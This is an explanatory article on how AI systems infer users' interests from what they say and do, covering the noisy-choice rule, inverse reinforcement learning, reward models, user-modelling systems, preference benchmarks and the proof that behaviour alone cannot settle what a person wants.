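# Inferring a user's best interests with learned models, and the risks of putting inferred interests in place of stated ones

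## What are a user's interests, and why can they differ from what the user says or does?

Many AI systems act on an estimate of what the person using them wants. A video site ranks clips by how likely a viewer is to watch them, and a chat assistant uses the likely purpose of a request to fill in details the user left out. These estimates are based on records such as clicks, purchases, ratings, and past conversations. A person's *interests* are what makes that person's life go better, and such records are an uncertain guide to them.

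*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The milk never runs out, and the pantry occasionally orders a sample of an unfamiliar food that the owner turns out to like. But the owner knows they can't resist Doritos, so they keep a few small bags in the house and no large ones. The small bags empty quickly, so the pantry replaces them with large bags, and then orders more large bags. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to, and would hardly mind losing the pantry.

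Every prediction in this story is correct. No one is cheating the owner either, because Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the maker sells the pantry like any other appliance and gains only if buyers stay happy with it. The maker hoped to learn what the owner would like to have in the house, but the data recorded only what the owner ate. More data of the same kind would improve the forecast of what the owner will eat, but not the maker's knowledge of what the owner would like to have there.

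What a user consumes can tell a system something about the user's interests, but how much depends on the item. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party host who sees an empty crisp bowl and refills it. A guest who ate the crisps may have loved them, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

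### The parts of such a system

The *user*, called the "principal" in some of the literature, is the person a system acts for. The *operator* is the organization that deploys the system and sets its instructions. The pantry's operator is its maker, and the operator of a chat assistant inside a bank's app is the bank.

A *learned model* is software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by programmers. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. The pantry's model would use the date, the contents of the shelves and the record of past meals to forecast what the owner will eat next. A system's *user model* is what it stores about one person's traits, goals and preferences. *Engagement* is measured use, such as clicks, replies, viewing time or session length.

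To decide what to do, a designer needs both a forecast and a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. Suppose the pantry's model correctly forecasts that the owner will eat 90 grams of crisps in a week with three small bags on the shelf and 400 grams in a week with two large ones. If the reward is the number of grams eaten, the small bags score 90 and the large ones 400. If the reward rises by a point per gram up to 100 grams and falls by a point for every gram beyond that, the small bags score 90 and the large ones −200, so the same forecasts lead to the opposite order.

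A reward function can encode a person's instructions, choices, better-informed preferences or well-being, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out. The mathematics doesn't favour any of these, so someone has to choose, and often the choice is made by default. Machine learning inherited from economics the assumption that people choose to satisfy their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this assumption into recommender systems, which select the items a person is shown. Many papers in that field are based on the assumption that the item a person is most likely to engage with is the one that person finds most rewarding.

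### Four things that can come apart

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in an instruction, a setting or a survey answer. A *revealed preference* is what their choices, taken at face value, suggest they want. A *considered preference* is what they would choose with adequate information, time to reflect and self-control. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, add the condition that the person has a richer set of options to choose from. A person's interests may differ from all of these preferences. An *inferred interest* is a system's estimate of a person's interests or considered preferences, and it can be wrong about either.

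Suppose a woman's stated preference, which she tells her AI assistant, is to learn programming. But every evening she pastes in the exercise, asks for finished code and moves on once it runs. A system that went by her choices would conclude that she prefers finished code, and might start offering it before she asked. If she knew how people who work that way tend to fare, and decided when she was rested instead of late at night, she might ask for explanations of the ideas she is trying to learn and finished code only for the tedious parts. Her interests could differ from all of these preferences. Perhaps she took up programming because her brother earns well at it, and she would have a better life as a nurse, though no amount of calm reflection would bring her to agree.

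Two small studies measured how well people learn or remember code when AI helps them write it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library and gave a random half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken right afterwards without AI, the assisted half averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial. The four people who handed all the coding to the assistant averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps the weaker learners delegated more. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT produced better code, but only 48% could accurately recall a line of it after the session, compared with 85% of those who worked alone.

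AI use does not always cause this harm, though. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI raised students' test scores, and that a smaller gain remained a week later. Access did not raise the students' own estimates of what they knew, so asking the woman whether she is learning might not give a reliable answer either. The kind of help she asks for seems to matter a good deal. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which the later drop in unaided performance occurred mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

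Her statement also changes what counts as good help. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, discusses nearly the same case. If someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it, relying on the assistant is fine. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities.

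### Why they come apart

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that people who work on AI now largely agree that revealed preferences are not enough to infer a user's interests. There are several reasons for this, and each distorts the evidence in a different way.

The simplest reason a user's choices can differ from their interests is missing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes an orphan raised by monks in a monastery from the earliest age. He can stay a monk, or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other two lives, but he might well have been better off leaving.

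Weak self-control can lead people to act against what they want. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) observes that a model which assumes people choose well apart from random slips may infer that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit truly prefers to smoke. Timing alone can also reverse a choice. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone who would take $5 today over $10 tomorrow but would rather have $10 next Sunday than $5 the day before, even though the amounts and the one-day wait are the same.

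Habit can make what users do differ from what they value, even without temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook in which the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, for both white and Black users in the United States. In a second audit, in India, the feed ranked Muslim friends' posts much lower for Hindu users. When asked directly, users valued the two groups' posts about equally. The feed learns from quick, half-automatic clicks, and the researchers think those clicks reflect a bias that users would disown. In support of this, the pattern was absent from Facebook's list of suggested new friends, where people choose more deliberately, and time pressure seemed to make the bias worse in a laboratory version.

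Sometimes people act against their interests because they lack good options. Many people complain about the angry tone of online discussion but engage with outrage anyway. They may be acting on impulse or underestimating the harm, but Lazar and colleagues also allow that they may have no good alternative. In that case, their choices show which of the available options they prefer, but not whether they would prefer one that isn't available.

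People also lower their wants to fit their circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that a person with a life of misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone luckier. For example, a tenant whose landlords have never repaired anything might ask an assistant how to live with damp and not think to ask how to get the wall fixed.

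People can also find it hard to put what they want into words. In an example from Askell and Carlsmith, a person who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from. Sometimes people have not yet formed a definite preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values as they go, and Lyngs and colleagues point out that the way a question is asked influences the answer. For example, people may pick different options depending on whether the same outcome is presented as a loss or a gain.

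No fixed rule of trusting words over actions, or actions over words, works in all these cases. The smoker's words are a better guide to his interests than his smoking. When someone cannot say what is wrong with a draft, their edits are probably more informative than their request. Comparing the tenant's words and actions would reveal no conflict. A system would have to know what causes the gap between a user's interests and what they say or do, and behaviour alone cannot establish that, as researchers have since formally proved.

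### What "better off" means

People also disagree about what interests consist of. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, following a division by Derek Parfit that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes before proposing a broader taxonomy. Hedonists hold that the best life has the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so a system built on that view would estimate how its user feels from hour to hour. Desire theorists hold that the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils their desires over the whole of it, so the system would estimate those desires and their ranking. The pantry owner's wish to keep fitting into their clothes might then outrank tonight's wish for crisps. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, so the system would estimate how much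 of those goods the user's life contains.

Every account of a user's interests that a designer might pick has a known difficulty. A system that scored only feelings would recommend plugging into Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give a person the experience of writing a great novel while they lay there. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. A system that simply counted fulfilled desires would recommend starting on the drug, and would also score highly an app that people crave daily. One repair is to count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Critics answer with the example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that grass-counting is then the best life for her. Those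 who do not must say that a considered preference can differ from a person's interests, and they risk being accused of élitism for contradicting her settled view of what is good for her.

Lyngs and colleagues satirise this dispute in a dialogue among executives of a fictional technology company who must agree on one number to optimise. A libertarian proposes engagement, corrected by occasionally asking users whether they are doing what they most want to be doing. A behavioural scientist would minimise the regret users report in hindsight. The company ethicist objects that regret is a poor guide because people can't know how their lives would have gone had they chosen differently, and would instead judge lives by the experience of older users or the teaching of a chosen guru. None of them offers a metric that withstands the others' objections.

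Gabriel thinks the disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow in practice, since most people accept a core that includes health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. That seems right for obvious cases, and it would be odd to defend the large crisp bags on any of the three accounts. But this shared core is less helpful for an assistant's everyday decisions, such as whether this person should study tonight or see her friends. Accepting an account of welfare also doesn't entitle anyone to act on it. A person can hold a demanding list of objective goods and still oppose all paternalism, meaning overriding or steering people's choices for their own good.

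### Why a system infers at all

A system that does exactly what the user says can also go wrong. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models, includes a more ordinary example, in which the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

Fuller instructions have limited value, because people leave out things they know. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to reproduce fully specified instructions through a chat window, and they conveyed the whole instruction 34% of the time. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested language models on three tasks with some of 60 plausible requirements left out of the instructions. The models could often guess the missing requirements, but inconsistently, and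 the guesses were more likely to get worse when the developer updated the model. Putting every requirement into one long instruction lowered performance. Later models may well handle long instructions better, but the user would still have to think of every requirement in advance. Some of what people want is so obvious to them that they would never mention it, such as keeping a program in its current programming language.

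The more a system does unsupervised, the more unstated details it has to fill in. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects models that carry out tasks on their own to supply missing details while keeping side effects under control. So the practical choice is how far to infer. Guessing that a user wants her code to stay in Python is an inference about her, and so is guessing that she would be better off writing it herself. Few users would object to the first kind of guess, but Askell and Carlsmith are wary of the second. They warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and they want the assistant to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

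## How do learned models infer what a user wants?

A system has to work backwards from what a user says and does to guess that she wants her code to stay in Python, or that she would rather learn to write it herself. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of model. A *forward model* predicts what people will do, given what they want and believe. An *inverse model* infers the wants and beliefs that would explain what they did. If a man walks down the street at lunchtime and turns into a burger joint, he probably wants a burger and probably knew the place was there.

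An inverse model, which infers what people want from what they choose, always contains a forward model of how their wants lead to choices. A mistake about how people choose therefore leads to a mistake about what they want. For example, if a man enters a burger restaurant to use the toilet, a model that assumes he went in to eat will wrongly infer that he wants a burger, even though it correctly observed him going in.

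### The noisy-choice rule

In the simplest forward model, people always choose what they want most. That is too strict to be useful, because a single slip would then count as proof. One accidental click on a video about carp fishing would show that the viewer preferred it to everything else on the screen. So designers usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not every time:

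P(choice a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

Here U(a), the *utility* of option a, measures how much the person wants it. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.72, to the power in the brackets, so every option gets a positive number and options with higher utility get much larger ones. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each option's number by the total for all the options gives its probability.

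The parameter β sets how closely choices follow wants. Say a user gives finished code a utility of 1 and an explanation a utility of 0. At β = 0 she picks at random, 50% each. At β = 1 she picks the finished code 73% of the time, and at β = 3 she picks it 95% of the time. As β grows further, she almost never picks the explanation. Researchers often call β a rationality parameter, which is a bit misleading. A low β means only that the model's utilities don't predict the choices well, which can happen because the person is in a hurry, misread the options, or cares about something the model leaves out. Choices alone don't determine β, because doubling β and halving every utility leaves all the predictions unchanged. Designers therefore often fix β at a convenient value and scale the utilities to match.

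The rule allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, such as the smoker's repeated failures to quit. Psychologists have documented systematic departures from rational choice since the 1970s, and researchers have built some of them into better formulas. Ho and Griffiths describe a data set of human choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. A neural network with no psychological theory built in predicted those choices better than any existing theory, but only after training on all the data. A mixture of the classic theories reached the same performance much faster. Although better forward models exist, at least for gambles in an experiment, Ho and Griffiths describe rationality with some added randomness as a common assumption in systems that interact with people.

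### From choices to a score

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies the reward function and the software learns which actions earn a high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers the reward function from a person's actions. The software starts with a candidate reward function, uses the noisy-choice rule to calculate how likely the person's actions would be under it, and adjusts the function to make those actions as likely as possible.

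Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Participants knew which colours were safe and which lost them 2 points a tile, and an algorithm had to estimate those values from their routes. If people keep walking around the purple tiles, for example, stepping on purple probably loses points. The estimates improved when the experimenters also asked participants to show an onlooker how the points worked. Such an algorithm seems to learn more from people who are trying to make themselves understood, as people presumably are when they type instructions to an assistant but not when they scroll through a feed.

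Developers of chat assistants often use a shorter version that needs no sequence of actions. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A *reward model*, trained on many such comparisons, gives each answer a score r, and predicts the rater's choice from the two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisy-choice rule with two options and β set to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 73%. If the rater picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's, with a larger adjustment the more confident the prediction was. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. This procedure uses no information about the eventual user unless the developer adds it, so the score otherwise reflects what a pool of raters tended to prefer when they compared two answers side by side.

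Recommender systems usually simplify further and skip the backwards step. One model forecasts how likely a viewer is to click on each item, and another may forecast how the viewer would answer a survey question about it. The system adds the forecasts up with weights:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(viewer would call it worth the time)

Few users answer the surveys, so the system has to predict how everyone else would answer from the responses of those who did. Suppose clip A has a 40% chance of a click and a 30% chance of a good survey answer, while clip B has 25% and 70%. If only clicks count, A wins by 0.40 to 0.25. If the survey gets half the weight of a click, B wins by 0.60 to 0.55. The weights play the same role as U in the noisy-choice rule, but the operator's staff set them rather than inferring them from what the viewer did. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026)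 describes optimising for clicks, viewing time or likes as still the standard practice.

### A worked example

The woman in the earlier example tells her assistant that she wants to learn programming, but four of her last five requests were for finished code. It is unclear from this whether she wants to learn or just wants the work done.

Bayes' rule turns a forward model into an inverse one. In the form that Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, use for any state of mind m, it reads:

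P(m given the actions) ∝ P(the actions given m) × P(m)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of m before seeing the actions. Suppose each of the two hypotheses has a prior of 50%. Suppose also that someone who wants finished work asks for it 80% of the time, and that a learner asks for it 40% of the time, since learners have tedious chores too. The probability of her exact sequence of requests is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819 if she wants finished work and 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.0154 if she is a learner. The probability that she wants finished work is then 0.0819 / (0.0819 + 0.0154), or 84%.

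Now suppose she has deadlines this week. A learner with deadlines might well ask for finished code 70% of the time, which makes the learner's figure 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.0720. The probability that she wants finished work drops to 53%, barely above where it started, even though her requests are the same in both calculations. Under the noisy-choice rule, a deadline raises the utility of finished code for a few days without changing what she hopes to be able to do by next year.

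Starting at 50% also ignores what she said. If her statement makes the learner hypothesis 80% likely at the outset, the results shift again:

| Probability that she wants finished work | Learners ask for finished code 40% of the time | Learners ask for finished code 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both hypotheses start at 50% | 84% | 53% |
| The learner hypothesis starts at 80% | 57% | 22% |

A designer could defend any of these four numbers, but the assistant would act differently depending on which one the designer chose. At 84% it might start sending finished code unasked, and at 22% it should probably offer explanations.

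More requests in the same proportions wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose she has asked for finished code 40 times out of 50, and the hypotheses start out equal. The odds that she wants finished work are about 19 million to one if learners ask for finished code 40% of the time, but less than four to one if they ask for it 70% of the time. So if she is a learner with constant deadlines, and the designer didn't allow for deadlines, the system assigns more and more probability to the wrong answer as requests accumulate. Treating every request as separate evidence makes this worse, because five requests on one frantic evening provide little more evidence than one.

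The example also has only the two hypotheses that someone wrote down. Both would be wrong if she asked for finished code and then studied it line by line. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, the kind of software behind chat assistants, to propose a small set of goals or beliefs that a person might have. The system discards the implausible ones, and the language model then estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. If the answer is still uncertain, the system adds further mental states or looks at earlier actions until the gain in certainty no longer justifies the extra computing.

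Doing all this for every action is slow, so the *MindZero* method trains a language model to produce the hypotheses and their probabilities in one step. During training, the model is given sequences of actions and proposes several goals for each. It earns more reward when those goals make the observed actions likely and are plausible in themselves, and it gets a bonus for keeping several possibilities open. In one household example, a helper watches someone lay a table, and one of the proposed goals becomes more probable when the person takes a second plate. Training data is easy to collect because nobody has to label the person's true goal. But a false goal that explains the actions well earns the same reward as a true one, so the method depends on the quality of its forward model, just as the hand calculation does.

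### User models in plain language

Language models can describe a user in ordinary sentences, which gives a much richer picture than a probability over two hypotheses. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that monitors everything on a user's screen and keeps a running list of statements about the user, each with a confidence score. For example, the list might include "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0, because the invitation was on the screen. The system might also infer that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, but with a confidence of 0.4 because nobody mentioned one.

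The system works in several steps:

1. It takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a model that can read images turns the screenshots into a written account of what was on the screen and what the user did.
2. An audit step uses the existing statements to judge whether the user would mind the system recording this. It should block a bank password, for example.
3. A language model writes a short explanation of what the activity suggests about the user, then a statement, then a confidence from 1 to 10. It also rates how quickly the statement will go out of date, since "is eating ice cream" lasts less long than "is a PhD student".
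4. A search step finds earlier statements on the same subject, with a preference for recent ones, and a language model sorts them into identical, similar and unrelated.
5. The language model rewrites the related statements in the light of the new one and gives them a new confidence.

Shaikh and colleagues illustrate the last step with statements about one of themselves. The list already held the statement that the user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, at confidence 6. A new statement, also at confidence 6, said that the user had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised statement was that the user is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, at confidence 10. No formula produced the 10. Shaikh and colleagues say that a language model's handling of text can be loosely interpreted as Bayesian updating, but the priors and likelihoods are never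 written down, so nobody can inspect them as one could in the example of the learner. The word "distracted" appeared in neither earlier statement, and it implies a view about what the user ought to have been doing.

To test the system, 18 people each gave it 200 of their own emails and judged a sample of the resulting statements. They marked 76% as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. The search and revision steps made no significant difference to accuracy (a stripped-down version got 74%), but they made the confidence scores more informative, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if not), so lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, while a version that revised its statements without searching for related ones scored 0.36.

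In a five-day trial on five people's computers, 79% of the sampled statements were accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than giving every statement 50% confidence. Shaikh and colleagues still regard the confidence scores as well calibrated and attribute the error to underconfidence, which they consider safer than overconfidence. That seems reasonable for an assistant that only makes suggestions. However, confidence scores that do no better than a constant 50% are a weak basis for deciding when to act, and all five participants were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances.

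The trial assistant, Gumbo, did use such scores to decide when to interrupt. It estimated the probability P that the user would value a suggestion, the benefit B of a useful suggestion, the harm F of a useless interruption and the harm M of withholding a useful suggestion. Interrupting has an expected value of P × B − (1 − P) × F, and staying silent has −P × M, so interrupting is better whenever P is greater than F / (B + F + M). If B is 6 and F and M are both 3, Gumbo should interrupt whenever P is above 25%. This rule still let through too many suggestions because it evaluates each one separately, so the researchers limited Gumbo to one per minute. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions strong or excellent.

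Some errors came from data that reflected someone else's wants. One participant in the email test found statements, made with fairly high confidence, that were based on a phishing email. The system had mistaken the bait for the participant's own interest. Others said that their inbox didn't represent their life, and people in the screen trial pointed out that it missed whatever they did on their phones. The same kind of record can also feed a "digital twin", a simulation that answers questions as the person would.

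### From activities to motives

Even a perfectly accurate list of this sort mostly describes what the user does. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that it could help people indulge, for example by cancelling meetings with an advisor to leave more time for ice cream. Zhao and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier system, tried to infer why users do what they do, using a method they call *behavior latticing*.

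The method begins with plain observations from a day's screenshots or a single chat. A language model then looks for groups of observations that recur, contradict each other or are in tension, and writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group. One observation can belong to several groups. An afternoon spent on administrative chores suggests overcommitment when grouped with volunteering for extra lab work, but procrastination when grouped with a pile of unfinished urgent tasks. The model then repeats the process on the insights. In the version the researchers tested, the first layer held observations, the second held insights about single days and the third held insights that connected several days. Each layer uses only the output of the layer below, which pushes the method towards interpretation but also means that a misreading in one layer can affect the layers above it.

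In one illustration, a user called Amy asks a chatbot to make her paper more theoretically grounded, then complains that the result is pretentious. The final insight drawn from these and other observations is that she wants to show theoretical sophistication and worries about seeming inaccessible. That may well be right, but she may have complained simply because the draft was bad.

Nine people gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves, half for statements from behavior latticing and half for statements from the General User Model. On a scale from −3 to 3, the lattice's statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the rater is, compared with −0.37 for the General User Model's. For accuracy, the lattice's statements averaged 1.30 and the General User Model's 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method adds depth without sacrificing accuracy, because the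 accuracy gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With nine raters, that is weak evidence of no loss, and some loss would be unsurprising when a system interprets behavior. The ratings also don't show whether an insight is specific to one person or would strike most busy students as deep and true.

In the second study, 12 other people ran the researchers' assistant, Dawn, for at least four days. The insights came from the first three days and the tasks from the last. For each task, participants rated some actions based on the insights and some based only on facts about the task, for a total of 140 actions. One participant was writing a report on AI and social media. The version without insights offered to draft an outline. The version with insights, including one about switching between sites when work felt uncertain, offered to break the job into small steps with scheduled breaks.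 On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the insight-based actions 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs and the others 3.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated both 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

That is encouraging, since it suggests that an assistant can attend to longer-term aims without becoming less useful in the short term. But participants were mostly rating proposals, and the study didn't measure whether the small steps would have led to a better report or to more learning.

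The system sometimes misinterpreted what it observed. One participant had cooked with friends during the study, and the system treated this as a problem because it took time from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that the cooking was bad for him, and nothing on his screen could have shown whether it was. The system had observed another participant only during spring break and described her holiday habits as if they were her character. A third found some of the system's insights "dramatized". The researchers suggest letting the model express uncertainty or decline to interpret, but they say that how to do this remains an open problem. Some people also found it uncomfortable to see such statements about themselves in writing.

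### How well do assistants infer preferences?

To score an inference, a tester has to know the right answer, but nobody can look up what a real person wants. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers) therefore use invented users whose preferences the researchers wrote.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 756 histories of conversations between simulated users and assistants, in which the user's preferences depend on the situation. One simulated researcher wants classical methods in anything Dr. Chen will read, because of past disagreements, and computational methods for Dr. Park, who likes new approaches. The user never states the preference but complains about drafts until the assistant gets it right. After eight such conversations, the model receives a new request that mentions, say, Dr. Chen, and must infer the preference that applies. None of the ten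 models exceeded 50% precision (the share of what a model inferred that was correct) or 65% recall (the share of the true preference that it found). The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1% and 64.6%.

Much of the difficulty was in identifying the relevant conversations. When the researchers supplied only those, scores rose by about 20 to 30 points. In a sample of the worst answers by one model, DeepSeek-R1, 86% of the errors came from applying a preference from the wrong situation, such as giving Dr. Chen what Dr. Park would like. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, more often ignored the history and guessed from the request alone. Acting on a preference was easier. When Kim and colleagues told the models the true preference, most wrote answers that scored above 9 out of 10.

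If the history doesn't contain the answer, a system can ask. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models on ten sets of problems, from competition mathematics to everyday social situations. The simulated users cared about how an answer was explained, for example how much jargon it used or how much reassurance it gave. They answered the model's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The researchers compared generic answers, answers given after the model had the chance to ask up to five questions, and answers from a model that had the full list of preferences from the start.

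In 61 of the 210 combinations of a model and a problem set, or 29%, trying to personalise the answers made them fit the user worse on average than generic ones. Each combination averages over many conversations, some better and some worse, so 29% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. They may have been guessing the user's preferences after one answer when they needed four. But forcing them to ask more helped only on the social problems and made the fit worse on mathematics and science. The share of right answers also fell, from 65.2% for generic replies to 60.1% after questioning. It was 61.8% when the models had the preferences from the start, so the conversation itself accounts for only a small part of the loss.

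All of those models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Results from 2026 suggest that newer models still have the problem, though some of the newer tests are harder.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 models on simulated users whose preferences change over six months of conversation. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but never the new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose the reply that fits her current preference from five options. One of the other options fits her old preference.

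The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, where guessing would get 20%, and ten models did worse than guessing. The researchers had kept only questions that five other models got wrong without the history, so the scores are a poor measure of how models do in ordinary conversations. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. For two of the newest models, supplying only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. So the models could find what the user had said, but failed to work out what her promotion implied.

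Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most events therefore leave preferences roughly unchanged, and an assistant that revised all its beliefs about a user's preferences after every piece of news would also make mistakes.

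A longer history of interactions may add little even when a user's preferences don't change. In *ComPASS* (2026), a test of AI companions that offer social support, access to earlier interactions raised the preference scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only about 4 to 7%, but lowered the scores of small general-purpose models.

The broadest recent test, *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), had 42 participants log their meals, work, shopping, exercise and moods for 28 to 44 days and answer 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. It then gave the logs to 54 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and had them predict the answers. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The best score from the full log was 55.0%, which rose to 73.2% when the model also received a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of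 the survey answers. Behaviour logs helped considerably more than profiles, and what a model learned about someone in one area of life carried over unevenly to others.

About half of the logged events were synthetic. The researchers generated them to fill gaps in the diaries and included clues to the participants' preferences, so scores would probably have been lower with the real diaries alone. The answer key was what participants said about themselves in a survey, so a model could score 100% by predicting their stated preferences and still be wrong about what is good for them.

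## Can behaviour alone reveal a user's interests?

Predicting everything a user would do, even in situations that never arise, would not reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a complete and correct account of someone's behaviour is consistent with any set of preferences.

The proof divides a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's good sense, biases, bad habits and lapses of memory. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Different pairs of p and R can produce the same behaviour, much as 12 is the product of 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4. Studying the behaviour more closely therefore won't reveal which pair is correct.

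Say the woman who is learning to program asks for finished code every weekday evening and for explanations every Saturday morning. At least five accounts of her fit these requests:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Finished code on weekdays, explanations on Saturdays | She always picks what she wants most |
| To learn | She picks well when rested and takes the easy option when tired |
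| To get the work done | She picks well on weekdays, but guilt makes her ask for explanations on Saturdays |
| Explanations on weekdays, finished code on Saturdays | She always picks what she wants least |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |

All five accounts predict the same requests, but they call for different help. If she wants to learn but gets tired, the assistant might offer her a hint on a Tuesday night. If she always picks what she wants most, it should just send the code.

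Behaviour alone can't distinguish a user who always picks what she wants most from one who always picks what she wants least. Suppose that on Tuesdays finished code is worth 1 to her and an explanation 0. If she maximises, she asks for the code. If the code is instead worth −1 and she minimises, she still asks for the code. In general, a perfect maximiser of a reward function R and a perfect minimiser of −R do the same thing in every situation, so an assistant that confused them would work as hard as it could against its user. The full theorem is that, for any R, there is a planner that ignores R and still produces the observed behaviour.

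### Why more data and simpler explanations don't help

More observations can't separate these accounts, because the proof already assumes that the observer has seen all possible behaviour. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling all the rewards makes no difference that matters, and watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments can narrow down what it wants. But if nobody knows how irrational the agent is, the accounts all fit its behaviour equally well in every new environment.

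In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long sound waves take to return, and needs physics, including the effects of temperature and salinity on the speed of sound, to turn those times into distances. Collecting more pings does not remove that need. Inferring people's interests from their behaviour similarly requires psychology, which the smart pantry lacked.

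Economists face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes behaviour as the combined result of a person's rewards, patience and beliefs about what will happen next. A researcher who is wrong about the patience or beliefs can reproduce the behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. Some predictions about how people would respond to a change are still correct despite such mistakes, so a model can be useful for forecasting even when its welfare estimates are unreliable.

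Hedging between a user's possible interests can at most halve the worst-case shortfall. Suppose a system must choose A or B for a user. One is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the system cannot determine which. A coin flip yields 0 on average, a shortfall of 1 from the best choice, while the wrong choice has a shortfall of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the system does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

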